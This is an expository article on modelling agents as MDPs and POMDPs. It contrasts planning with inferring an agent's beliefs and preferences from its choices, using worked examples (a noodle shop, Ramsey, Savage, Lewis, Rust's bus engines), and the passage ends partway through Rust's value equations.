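# Modelling agents as MDPs and POMDPs: choosing actions versus learning about an agent from its actions

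## Two uses of the same model of a decision-maker

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a world that responds partly at random. The agent can be a person, an animal, a firm or a machine. At each step it sees the state of the world and chooses an action, which earns it some reward and moves the world to a new state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state directly, so it forms beliefs about the state from its observations and acts on those beliefs. MDPs came out of operations research in the 1950s, and the control theorist Karl Johan Åström described the partially observable version in 1965.

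These models have two uses. An engineer who knows what a warehouse robot is for can compute what it should do in every situation it might meet. This is the *forward problem*, also called planning or control. A psychologist who has watched somebody walk around a building may want to infer the preferences and beliefs behind their steps. This is the *inverse problem*, and whoever works on it is called the *observer*. Both problems start from the same equations, but a method that is excellent for one can be a poor choice for the other.

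### Markov decision processes

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build an MDP from four ingredients:

- a set of states $S$;
- a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function, here written $U(s,a)$ because economists call it utility, which gives the reward the agent can expect at once from action $a$ in state $s$.

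The Markov assumption is that the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its action probabilities, in every state. Unlike an everyday plan, it covers even the states that the agent hopes never to reach. The best policy may depend on how much time remains, because an agent on its last step has no reason to invest in later rewards. If the process has no end, rewards are usually multiplied by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. This keeps the total finite, and at least one optimal policy then does not depend on time.

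To compare actions, the agent needs to know what each is worth in the long run. Write $EU_s[a]$ for the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and carrying on from there. Then

$$EU_s[a] = U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[EU_{s'}[a']\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is whatever the agent will do when it gets there. An optimal agent will do the best thing available. The definition looks circular, but on the last step the second term vanishes, so one can start at the end and work backwards.

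A very small example comes from the online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (2017), by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan. An agent stands at 0 on the line of integers. It has four steps, and at each it can move one place left, move one place right or stay. The reward is 1 for acting at position 3 and 0 everywhere else. (Arriving at 3 with no steps left earns nothing, because the agent must still act there.) This table gives the most that the agent can collect from each position:

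| Steps left | At 0 | At 1 | At 2 | At 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The first row is the reward function. Each later entry is the reward at that position plus the best value in the row above that one move can reach. At position 0 with four steps left, moving right leads to position 1 with three steps left, which is worth 1. Staying leads to position 0 with three steps left, which is worth 0, and going left is no better. So the agent moves right three times and collects the reward at position 3 on its last step.

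There are 81 possible sequences of four actions, and each further step would triple that number. The table avoids checking them all by storing the value of each position once for each number of steps left, however many routes lead there. Value iteration, the algorithm Kaelbling and colleagues use, applies the same backward sweep to any finite MDP. With an infinite horizon, it stops when another sweep barely changes the values.

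All this assumes that the transition probabilities are known. When they aren't, *reinforcement learning* estimates the values from experience, one sampled step at a time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) classifies this as work on the forward problem too. The classification matters because the word "learning" misleadingly suggests finding out what another agent wants, when a reinforcement learner finds out which actions bring the most reward.

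### When the agent cannot see the state

A POMDP adds a set of possible observations and the probability $O(s',a,o)$ of observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent keeps a *belief* $b$, which gives a probability $b(s)$ to every state. After each action and observation it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

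The sum combines the old belief with the effect of the action to give the probability of being in $s'$ before the observation. Multiplying by $O$ gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four squares in a row, the third of which is a goal. The agent recognises the goal when it stands on it, but the other three squares look alike. A move east works with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west. A move into the wall at either end leaves the agent where it was. At first, the agent believes it is equally likely to be on squares 1, 2 and 4. It moves east. Before it looks, the four squares have probabilities of about 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. It doesn't see the goal, so the probability of square 3 drops to zero, and rescaling gives a belief of 0.10,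 0.45, 0 and 0.45. It moves east again and still sees no goal. The probability of square 4 is now about 0.74, because an agent that started on square 1 or 2 would probably have reached the goal by now.

The current belief summarizes everything in the agent's history that is relevant to its next choice. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, and its policy maps beliefs to actions. This means the model needs no separate category of information-gathering actions. For example, asking for directions takes a robot some time but improves its belief, and the expected-value calculation accounts for both effects.

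POMDPs are much harder to solve than MDPs because the policy has to cover a continuum of beliefs, and the sequences of actions and observations that could produce those beliefs multiply with every step. Ordinary MDPs can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the problem, but *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that the partially observed version is PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists think such problems are even less likely to have fast solutions than NP-complete ones. Even unlimited computation in advance probably would not give the agent an efficient way to carry out the optimal policy.

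### Noisy choice and Bayes' rule

An observer watches the agent on the line of integers described earlier. The observer knows that the agent has four steps and that a reward of 1 lies at either 3 or −3, and thinks the two locations equally likely. If the agent always takes the best action, the observer can conclude from one step to the right that the reward is at 3.

But the agent might stay where it is, which a strict optimiser would never do, whether its reward was at 3 or at −3. Both hypotheses give this action probability zero, so applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. A single mistake rules out both hypotheses, and people and animals make mistakes all the time. The inverse problem therefore needs a model of choice that gives some probability to suboptimal actions.

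The usual one is *softmax choice*. The probability $C(a;s)$ that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$C(a;s) \propto e^{\alpha\, EU_s[a]}$$

where the constant $\alpha$ controls the noise. At $\alpha = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches a strict optimiser. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, which seems about right for people: a softmax hiker may dawdle on a safe path but will seldom walk off a cliff. The rule is also smooth, so a small change in the rewards makes a small change in the choice probabilities, and this helps when fitting rewards to data. Other noise models would serve, provided that they give every action the observer might see some chance of happening.

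This noise is in the agent's choices and is separate from randomness in the world. A good planner allows for a slippery path by choosing another route. Softmax noise makes the agent depart from its best choice even when the path is dry.

With $\alpha = 2$ and the reward at 3, the agent moves right on its first step with probability 0.60, and stays or moves left with probability 0.20 each. If it keeps moving right, the probability of moving right rises to 0.71 on the second step and 0.79 on the third. The probability starts lower because the recursion averages over the agent's future actions, which are also noisy. A reward three steps away is therefore worth less to an agent that expects to make mistakes on the way.

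Now the inverse problem takes one line. Let $\theta$ be a complete description of an agent: its reward function, its noise level $\alpha$ and, in a POMDP, its starting belief. Given actions $a_0, \dots, a_n$ in states $s_0, \dots, s_n$,

$$P(\theta \mid a_0,\dots,a_n) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,\prod_{i=0}^{n} C_\theta(a_i; s_i)$$

The observer starts with a prior probability for each description and multiplies it by the probability of every choice the agent made if that description were true. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses this form of inference, with extra parameters in $\theta$ for agents that plan badly.

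For the agent on the line (with $\alpha = 2$ known), one move to the right raises the observer's probability of a reward at 3 from 0.5 to 0.75. A second raises it to 0.87 and a third to 0.94. If the agent stays put on its first step, the probability remains at 0.5, because that mistake is equally likely under both hypotheses, and the observer can still learn from later moves.

In both MDPs and POMDPs, the observer must solve the forward problem for each candidate $\theta$ before computing any choice probabilities, so the planning computation is repeated for every candidate. In a POMDP, the choice probabilities also depend on what the agent believed at each moment. The observer must therefore replay the belief updates for each candidate, starting from the initial belief that $\theta$ specifies, and this requires knowing what the agent saw.

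More data does not always help, either. Doubling all the rewards and halving $\alpha$ leaves every choice probability the same, so no amount of observed behaviour can distinguish the two descriptions. Some pairs of beliefs and preferences are also indistinguishable. For example, a person may walk to a closed shop because they don't know it is closed or because they want the exercise.

### How the two uses differ

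The distinction between the two uses organises *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*. Its early chapters build agents that solve MDPs and POMDPs, and its later ones turn the same agents into models of human behaviour. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, where Evans worked, described the aim as richer models of human planning, including its biases and limits. The four authors set the uses side by side roughly like this:

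| | Solve a practical decision problem | Learn a person's preferences and beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks | Define a suitable reward function and decision problem, then solve it | Collect data by observation or experiment, then infer the parameters and predict future behaviour |
| Use an optimal model? | Yes, if it is tractable | Yes, if it fits human data |
| Branches of research | Reinforcement learning, game and decision theory, experimental design | Inverse reinforcement learning, structural estimation, inverse planning |
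| Home disciplines | Machine learning and statistics, operations research, normative economics | Machine learning, positive economics, psychology, neuroscience |

(*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the machine-learning name for inferring a reward function from behaviour. *Structural estimation* is what economists call fitting the parameters of a decision model to observed choices. Normative economics concerns what people ought to choose, and positive economics what they do choose.)

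The row about optimality matters most. Someone designing a robot wants an optimal policy and settles for less only when it can't be computed in time, whereas for someone studying a person, optimality is an assumption about that person that may be false. Evans et al. cite laboratory experiments in which people make systematic errors on POMDPs small enough for a computer to solve easily. An exact solver would be the right tool for acting in those tasks but a bad model of the people in them. A cruder planner that no engineer would choose for the tasks might predict people's behaviour better.

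An optimal agent can have any reward function and any starting belief, so an observer can often explain odd behaviour by a false belief and still assume that the agent plans well. The softmax rule can account for some of the remaining odd behaviour as random error. It is poorly suited to errors that recur in the same form, as when people procrastinate or give in to temptation.

Rawat sees a similar division between disciplines. He describes an "inference culture" in economics, which aims to understand the world, and a "control culture" in reinforcement learning, which aims to act in it. Econometricians focus on estimating the objective and the law of motion, and the optimal policy is a by-product of those estimates. Engineers usually take the objective and law of motion as given and ask whether they can compute the policy and run it in the time available.

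An econometrician typically has a fixed record of choices that people made for their own reasons, and the main concern is *identifiability*, meaning whether unlimited data of that kind would single out one answer. A reinforcement-learning researcher often has a simulator that can generate millions of new trials, so computing time is the main limit. Econometricians also use the word "model" to include preferences and beliefs, while reinforcement-learning researchers often use it to mean just a simulator.

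Rawat's distinction does not quite match the one between forward and inverse problems, though. Offline reinforcement learning starts from a fixed log of past decisions, much as an econometrician does, but its purpose is to choose a good policy. Whether a problem is forward or inverse therefore depends on whether the goal is to choose an action or to describe an agent, and not on the kind of data used.

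The two uses are also connected in practice. Writing down a reward function that reflects what people want is often the hard part of a real decision problem, and one way to get that function is to infer it from their behaviour.

### Planning as inference

*Planning as inference* is a technique for choosing actions, although it sounds like the inverse problem of learning about an agent from its actions. The online book introduces it with the example of Tom, who wants pizza and is near an Italian restaurant that serves it and a French one that does not. Tom could compare the two options directly. Or he could imagine picking a restaurant at random, suppose that he ended up eating pizza, and infer which restaurant he must have picked. The answer is the Italian one, so he goes there.

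*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) traces the approach to work by Attias in 2003 and by Toussaint and Storkey in 2006. It lets programmers reuse existing algorithms for Bayesian inference. But Tom conditions on something he hopes for rather than on an observation. The model assumes his taste for pizza from the start, and the inference produces an action. The approach therefore solves the forward problem and reveals nothing new about Tom.

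Choosing an action by conditioning on a good outcome also needs care when outcomes are random. Suppose Tom now cares about the quality of the meal, which is worth −10 if bad, 6 if good and 8 if spectacular. These outcomes have probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 at the Italian restaurant, and 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 at the French one. The expected values are 3.2 and 5.3, so he should eat French. If he instead assumes that the meal was spectacular and infers where he ate, the Italian restaurant has probability 0.8, given that both were equally likely beforehand. This inference favours the Italian restaurant because a spectacular meal is more likely there, but it ignores the higher risk of a bad one.

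A softer version weights each outcome by the exponential of its value, but it has the same problem. With the numbers above, it gives the Italian restaurant a probability of 0.62, because $e^8$ is about seven times $e^6$ and the bad nights count for almost nothing. Softmax choice takes the expected value first and then the exponential, which gives the French restaurant a probability of 0.89. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) calls the general fault "optimistic inference", in which conditioning on a goal favours courses of events that happen to go well.

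*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) concludes that planning is a distinct type of inference, and that the standard types are adequate substitutes only when the world has little randomness. Its method multiplies the rewards by a risk parameter before taking exponentials. As the parameter shrinks towards zero, the preference for gambles disappears and the method maximises ordinary expected reward, so Tom would go back to the French restaurant. The method takes the transition probabilities and rewards as inputs and outputs a policy.

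It is understandable to confuse choosing actions with the inverse problem of learning about an agent from its actions, because programs for the inverse problem often contain both kinds of inference. *Social Cognition*, a chapter in an online textbook on probabilistic models of the mind, models an agent's choice as an inference that conditions on an outcome the agent wants and returns the probability of each action. An observer's program can then wrap a second inference around this one, which conditions on the actions the agent took and returns beliefs about the agent.

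## A walk to a noodle shop, solved forwards and then backwards

A woman leaving her office for lunch can turn left to a noodle shop that may be shut or right to a café that is certainly open. She can't see from the office door whether the noodle shop is open, so this is a small POMDP. The example simplifies one from Evans and colleagues, whose agent walks around a grid containing a noodle shop, a vegetarian café and two doughnut stores.

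Lunch at the café is worth 3 to her and noodles are worth $N$. She thinks the noodle shop is open with probability $b$. If she finds it shut, she walks back to the café, and the extra walking reduces the value of lunch there by 2, to 1.

### Choosing a direction

Turning right is worth 3. Turning left is worth

$$EU[\text{left}] = bN + (1-b)(3-2) = 1 + b(N-1)$$

so left is better when $b(N-1)$ exceeds 2. If noodles are worth 5, she should go left when she thinks the shop is more likely than not to be open. If they are worth 10, a probability of 0.23 is enough. If they are worth 3 or less, she should turn right whatever she believes.

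The calculation uses her belief about whether the shop is open, so with $N = 5$ and $b = 0.9$, left is the correct choice even on a day when the shop turns out to be shut.

It also gives the value of first finding out whether the shop is open. Suppose $N = 5$ and $b = 0.5$, so that both directions are worth 3. If she could phone the shop, she would get 5 when it was open and 3 when it was shut, an average of 4. Phoning would therefore add 1 to her average, and would be worth doing if the trouble of phoning subtracted less than that. At $b = 0.9$ it would add only 0.2, because she would nearly always hear what she already expected.

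### Working back from the turn she takes

Now an observer across the street sees which way she turns. The observer knows everything about the problem except $N$, which may be 1 or 5, and $b$, which may be 0.1 or 0.9. All four combinations are equally likely at first. She makes softmax choices with $\alpha = 1$, so she turns left with probability $1/(1+e^{3-EU[\text{left}]})$. That gives these likelihoods:

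| Value of noodles, $N$ | Her belief that the shop is open, $b$ | Value of going left | Probability of left | Probability of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.832 | 0.168 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.168 | 0.832 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.119 | 0.881 |

Suppose she goes left. The four probabilities of left add up to 1.238, and the two rows with $N = 5$ contribute 1.000 of that. The observer's probability that she likes noodles therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.81. By the same method, the probability that $b = 0.9$ rises to 0.77. Only one of the four descriptions makes a left turn likely, so the observer learns about her taste and her belief together.

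A right turn is less informative, because three of the four descriptions make it likely. The probabilities of right add up to 2.762, and the probability that $N = 5$ falls only to $1.000/2.762$, or 0.36. She may dislike noodles, or she may like them and think the shop is shut. If a colleague then mentions that she thought it was shut, the probability that she likes noodles goes back up to 0.49. With that belief, she would be about equally likely to turn right whether or not she liked noodles, so the turn is little evidence about her taste. If the colleague instead reports that she thought it was open, the probability drops to 0.16.

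In the forward problem, belief and reward are separate inputs, and she can change either one and recompute. In the inverse problem, either one could explain the same action, so a mistake about one leads to a mistake about the other. Suppose the observer can see that the shop is open and wrongly assumes that she knows this too. The observer then sets $b = 1$, which gives a right turn probability 0.119 if $N = 5$ and 0.881 if $N = 1$, and the observer's probability that she likes noodles falls to 0.12.

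Watching for longer makes that mistake worse. Suppose she turns right ten days in a row and never learns whether the noodle shop is open. The observer who allows for both beliefs now gives a probability of 0.22 that she likes noodles, while the observer who assumes she knows the shop is open gives about two in a billion.

Even an observer with the right model can't always separate the two, because her choice depends on $b$ and $N$ only through the product $b(N-1)$. A woman with $b = 0.9$ and $N = 5$ goes left exactly as often as a woman with $b = 0.4$ and $N = 10$, so observing more lunches would not distinguish them. Some changes to the rewards alone also leave the policy unchanged, as the bus engine example in the next section shows. Evans and colleagues' model produced a similar pattern on the grid. A taste for noodles best explained their agent's route if the agent strongly believed that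 the noodle shop was open, but if it did not, every value for noodles explained the route equally well.

But a different kind of choice can distinguish them. Suppose a shortcut removes the penalty for walking back from a closed shop. Going left is then worth 4.8 to the first woman and 5.8 to the second, and their probabilities of going left become 0.86 and 0.94. A phone call to the shop would also be informative, because a woman who prefers the café anyway has no use for the answer.

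The observer may also want to learn about the shop. Suppose people who work nearby have $b = 0.9$ on days when it is open and $b = 0.1$ on days when it is shut. A stranger who thinks both kinds of day equally likely, and sees one of these people turn left, should raise the probability that the shop is open to 0.77. *Probabilistic Models for Agent's Beliefs and Decisions* (Milch and Koller, 2000) built a logic for reasoning from an agent's actions to its mental states and to facts about the world that the observer cannot see. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum) made the same joint inference in a POMDP, and a later section describes its experiments on how people do it.

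### Ramsey's coin

Philosophers and statisticians worked on this problem long before computers existed. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, proposed a way to measure belief and desire together in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. His idea was to offer a person extra choices, and to begin with an event the person does not care about in itself, which he called an *ethically neutral* proposition.

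A coin toss will do. Offer the woman noodles on heads and the café's lunch on tails, or the reverse. Suppose she prefers noodles to the café but has no preference between these two gambles. If $h$ is her probability of heads, then

$$hN + 3(1-h) = 3h + N(1-h)$$

and $h$ must be one half. *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives the general derivation, which starts with outcomes whose value might depend on how the coin lands. Neutrality is what allows that dependence to drop out. Whether the noodle shop is open would be a bad choice of event for this step, because she may well care about it.

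We can then use the coin to measure her desires. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so we can give the café the value 3 and the walk back from a closed shop the value 1. If she is indifferent between the café for certain and a coin toss between noodles and the walk back, the value of noodles, $N$, must be as far above 3 as 1 is below it, so $N = 5$.

Once we have a scale of her values, we can use it to measure her other beliefs. We find a guaranteed lunch that she likes exactly as much as setting off to the left, and use more coin tosses to place that lunch on the scale. If its value is 4.6, then $4.6 = 5b + (1-b)$, so $b = 0.9$.

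Ramsey recovers both numbers by adding choices that she would never face on an ordinary lunch break. His method also assumes that she maximises expected value exactly, though he did not think people were so precise. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) quotes his reason for leaving details of the theory unfinished: it would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two".

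### Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, gave a complete version in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In Savage's framework an *act* assigns an outcome to every state of the world. Turning left, for example, assigns noodles to the state in which the shop is open and a walk back to the state in which it is shut. Savage supposed that a person has preferences over all such acts, including ones that nobody could ever offer, and listed axioms for those preferences. If they hold, the person chooses as if maximising

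$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))$$

where $f(s)$ is the outcome of act $f$ in state $s$, $p$ is a probability and $u$ a utility. The theorem then adds that only one $p$ will do, and that $u$ is unique apart from its zero and its unit.

We can infer the woman's probabilities from her choices between bets. She can choose between £10 if the noodle shop is open and £10 if three coin tosses include at least one head. If she bets on the shop, she thinks the probability that it is open is more than 7/8. If she prefers the coin bet when there are four tosses, she thinks the probability is less than 15/16. Longer runs of tosses narrow the range further. Savage did not have to assume a neutral coin at the start, because his axioms require a set of states that she can divide as finely as she likes.

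Two of Savage's axioms, P3 and P4, are meant to stop her tastes from interfering with the bets. P3 requires her to rank outcomes in the same order in every state she thinks possible. P4 requires that the size of the prize not change which event she prefers to bet on. She violates P3 if, for example, she prefers an umbrella to sunglasses in rain but prefers the sunglasses in sunshine.

### Outcomes that are worth more in some states

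These axioms keep the order of her tastes constant across states, but they don't keep the intensity constant. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, sets out the consequence in one line. Take any other probability $q$ that gives every state some chance. Then

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) = \sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(f(s))\right]$$

The bracket is a new utility function in which an outcome's value depends on the state where she gets it. Every act keeps its expected value, so her preferences between acts don't change and still satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

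Here are two descriptions of the woman at the office door:

| | Description A | Description B |
|---|---|---|
| Her probability that the noodle shop is open | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Noodles, when the shop is open | 5 | 9 |
| Walking back, when it is shut | 1 | 0.2 |
| The café, when the noodle shop is open | 3 | 5.4 |
| The café, when the noodle shop is shut | 3 | 0.6 |
| Expected value of left | 4.6 | 4.6 |
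| Expected value of right | 3 | 3 |

Description B multiplies every value by 1.8 on days when the noodle shop is open and by 0.2 on days when it is shut. It seems strange for the value of a café to depend on whether the noodle shop is open, but the shortcut that separated beliefs from preferences earlier can't distinguish the two descriptions, because left becomes worth 4.8 under both. Coin tosses and bets on the shop can't distinguish them either, as long as she chooses before finding out whether it is open.

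The observer can use softmax choice to tell A from B only if they assume that her choices are equally noisy on both kinds of day. If she is told that the shop is open, the gap between noodles and the café is 2 under A and 3.6 under B, so she goes left with probability 0.88 under A and 0.97 under B. But if $\alpha$ can also depend on the state, dividing it by 1.8 under B makes these probabilities equal.

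Less strange cases are easy to find. Aumann (1987), *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, describes a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. He thinks she has an even chance of surviving, but he would rather bet £100 on her survival than on a coin, because money would mean little to him if she died. An observer who applies Savage's method will wrongly conclude that he is optimistic about her chances.

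The economist Edi Karni concludes that the unique probability in Savage's theorem depends on a convention that the utility function is the same in every state. Neither the axioms nor the choices they cover require this. Baccelli finds that Ramsey's method has the same problem. If an agent is indifferent to swapping the prizes on heads and tails, she may give heads a probability of one half, or she may give it one third and value every prize twice as much when heads comes up. Calling the coin neutral rules out the second possibility by assumption.

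### What would make the beliefs recoverable

One reply to Aumann's example is to describe the outcomes more fully. "£100 and a living wife" and "£100 as a widower" are different outcomes, so they can have different utilities even if utility doesn't depend on the state. But Savage's theorem needs preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, so the husband would have to say how much he would like £100 and a living wife in the event that she dies.

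Karni and David Schmeidler add a second set of preferences. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences*, which generalises their 1980 result, assumes that a person can also compare lotteries over state-prize pairs. The woman at the office door might compare lunch at the café on a day when the noodle shop is open with the same lunch on a day when it is shut. If she is indifferent, description B is wrong. The resulting probability is unique among the states in which she cares which prize she gets.

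The second set of preferences has to contain real information. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) compares this system with a related one by Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind, in which the theorist picks an auxiliary probability arbitrarily and a unique answer is not guaranteed. The comparisons that do guarantee one are hypothetical, because nobody can choose whether the noodle shop will be open, so the observer has to ask her about them. Asking her is sensible in practice, but it gives up the original aim of recovering beliefs from choices alone.

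Drèze's reply keeps to choices but needs an agent who can influence the state, a situation economists call *moral hazard*. Suppose the noodle cook is a friend, who will make an effort to open if she asks, and asking costs her nothing. The chance that the shop is open is then 0.9 if she asks and 0.6 if she doesn't. She asks when she wants noodles, and keeps quiet when she has bet on the shop being shut. Any rival description has to multiply the probability of "open" by some factor $x$ and that of "shut" by some factor $y$, and the results have to add up to 1 in both cases:

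$$0.9x + 0.1y = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6x + 0.4y = 1$$

The only solution is $x = y = 1$, so there is no rival description. Without the friendly cook, only the first equation applies, and it has infinitely many solutions. One of them, $x = 5/9$ and $y = 5$, gives description B.

Baccelli proves the general version, which says that with $n$ states, the beliefs are unique if her influence can produce $n$ linearly independent probability distributions. The proof assumes that exerting influence lowers her utility by the same amount whatever she does, and that the factors are the same for every act. Baccelli regards the second assumption as weaker than Savage's convention but of the same kind, since no choice could test it.

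Baccelli shows that an agent's beliefs can sometimes be recovered from its choices without such influence, which Drèze and Karni both thought was necessary. Suppose the woman has no friend in the kitchen, but is unsure of the probability that the shop is open and puts it anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9. If she is cautious, she judges each act by the probability that is worst for it, which is 0.6 for going left and 0.9 for a bet on the shop being shut. The same two equations apply and again have one solution.

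This helps less than one might hope. For an ordinary POMDP agent, which has a single belief and maximises expected utility, the difficulty remains wherever the agent can't influence the state. A cautious agent's range of probabilities may reflect its dislike of uncertainty as well as its beliefs.

A and B predict equally well where she will have lunch, but the difference between them matters to an observer deciding whether to correct her. If the shop opens nine days in ten, she is right under A and badly misinformed under B. *Realism and representations in decision theory* similarly argues that two representations can fit exactly the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

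### Lewis and the charitable observer

The American philosopher David Lewis approached the same gap from the philosophy of mind. *Radical Interpretation* (Lewis, 1974) imagines somebody who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, including his whole history, and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis used this all-knowing observer to ask how the physical facts could settle the facts about Karl's mind at all, not to propose a practical method.

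Lewis lists six principles that connect the two, four of them mainly about language. The two that matter most here are:

- the Rationalization Principle, by which Karl's behaviour should have the highest expected utility given the beliefs and desires that the observer ascribes to him;
- the Principle of Charity, by which those beliefs and desires should be ones that the observer would have had in Karl's place.

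Ramsey and Savage also assumed Rationalization. (It has no noise term, but Lewis asks only that Karl conform to the principles "more or less".) Charity is a new assumption. In its more careful form, it requires a common method of reasoning that would lead from the observer's evidence to roughly the observer's beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly Karl's beliefs. It likewise requires a common stock of basic values.

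Charity lets the observer use what the woman at the office door has seen. Suppose she has passed the noodle shop eight times and found it open every time. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives $b = 9/10$. If she had found it shut every time, the rule would give $b = 1/10$. The observer can therefore infer her belief from her history before she turns either way, so her turn is evidence only about how much she wants noodles.

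Charity also gives a reason to reject description B, since hardly anyone enjoys a café nine times as much when the noodle shop down the road is open. It handles the case of Aumann's husband better than Savage's convention does, because most people can imagine caring less about money after a death. An observer who uses Bayes' rule has to put these judgements into the prior, because A and B assign the same probability to every choice the agent makes before learning the state. If the observer starts out thinking A a hundred times as likely as B, no number of such choices will change that ratio. If the agent is the rare person whom B describes, the charitable observer will be wrong about her, and seeing more of these choices won't correct the mistake.

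Lewis favours working out Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating his speech as more behaviour to explain, and then determining what his words mean. The woman's remark that the shop is probably open would be useful evidence, but the observer would still have to ask why she made it.

Lewis accepted that some cases have no determinate answer, such as the confused desires of a compulsive thief, where no description fits all the principles well. But Lewis denied that two different sets of beliefs and desires could both fit perfectly, and wrote that a proof that they could would show only that some constraint was still missing. Lewis rightly calls this a credo. The rescaling argument proves that Rationalization alone leaves many perfect fits, so Charity and any other constraints must narrow these down. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) added one such constraint, conceding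 that the original question was too individualistic because it considered Karl apart from others of his kind.

Charity can narrow down the woman's beliefs only as far as her evidence does, and sensible methods of reasoning can reach slightly different beliefs from the same evidence. Another standard rule adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure, so eight open days out of eight give $b = 0.94$. If she turns left as often as description A predicts, an observer who uses Laplace's rule will conclude that noodles are worth 5 to her, while one who uses the other rule will conclude about 4.8.

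## When to replace a bus engine, and what a manager's replacements reveal

Harold Zurcher managed maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. When something failed on an old bus, he could repair that part or install a rebuilt engine. Replacing an engine too early wastes money, but waiting too long leads to breakdowns on the road. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), the economist John Rust modelled this choice as an MDP and inferred from ten years of Zurcher's records the costs that would explain his decisions.

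The state is the mileage $x$ on the current engine. Each month Zurcher either keeps the engine or replaces it. Keeping it costs $c(x)$, which includes maintenance, fuel, insurance and the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down. Replacing it costs $K$ and returns the mileage to zero. After either choice, the bus covers a random distance before the next decision. A cost that Zurcher pays every month whatever he does can't affect his choice, so we can set $c(0) = 0$ and let $c(x)$ measure how much running costs rise with mileage.

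### Choosing a mileage

Suppose that an engine costs $7,500, that a bus covers exactly 3,000 miles a month, and that monthly running costs rise by $2.50 for every 5,000 miles on the engine. These are round numbers of about the right size for Madison. A manager who ignores discounting wants the lowest average cost per month:

| Replace at | Months per engine | Engine cost per month | Average extra running cost per month | Total |
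|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 miles | 67 | $112.50 | $50.00 | $162.50 |
| 300,000 miles | 100 | $75.00 | $75.00 | $150.00 |
| 400,000 miles | 133 | $56.25 | $100.00 | $156.25 |

The best mileage at which to replace the engine is 300,000. By then the extra running cost has reached $150 a month, which is also the average monthly cost of owning an engine under this policy, so keeping the engine longer would raise the average. If monthly running costs rise by $a$ dollars per mile and the bus covers $m$ miles a month, the threshold is $\sqrt{2mK/a}$. Rust's simplest model includes discounting and random mileage, and its optimal policy is also to replace the engine at a threshold mileage.

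Suppose an observer sees a manager replace every engine at exactly 300,000 miles. From the formula, the observer can work out only the ratio of $K$ to $a$. A $15,000 engine whose running costs rise by $5 per 5,000 miles has the same threshold. If an invoice shows that the engine cost $7,500, the observer can then calculate $a$.

### What Zurcher knew and Rust did not

Zurcher's replacements fit no single threshold. He replaced one engine at 82,400 miles and another at 387,300.

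The usual remedy would be to add a random error to the threshold rule. Rust thought this inconsistent, because Zurcher would optimise in the economic half of the model but randomly fail to in the statistical half. Rust supposed instead that Zurcher had information that was missing from the records. A driver might have reported that the bus was running well, or every service bay might have been full. These hidden factors add something to the value of each option every month, and Zurcher sees them before choosing the better option.

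Rust gave the hidden factors an extreme-value distribution, which makes the choice probabilities exactly softmax. The units of cost are arbitrary at this stage, so he could choose them to make $\alpha = 1$. The same formula can therefore describe a person who makes noisy mistakes or one who makes no mistakes but knows more than the observer.

The two readings treat the future differently. An agent that expects to make mistakes averages over its later actions, as the agent on the line of integers did. Zurcher expects to choose well next month using information he doesn't have yet, so having two options is worth more to him than having only the better one. With discount factor $\beta$, the values are

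$$EU_x[\text{keep}] = -c(x) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[V(x') \mid x]$$

$$EU_x[\text{replace}] = -K + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[V(x') \mid 0]$$

$$V(x) = \log\left(e^{EU_x[\text{keep}]} + e^{EU_x[\text{replace}]}\right)$$

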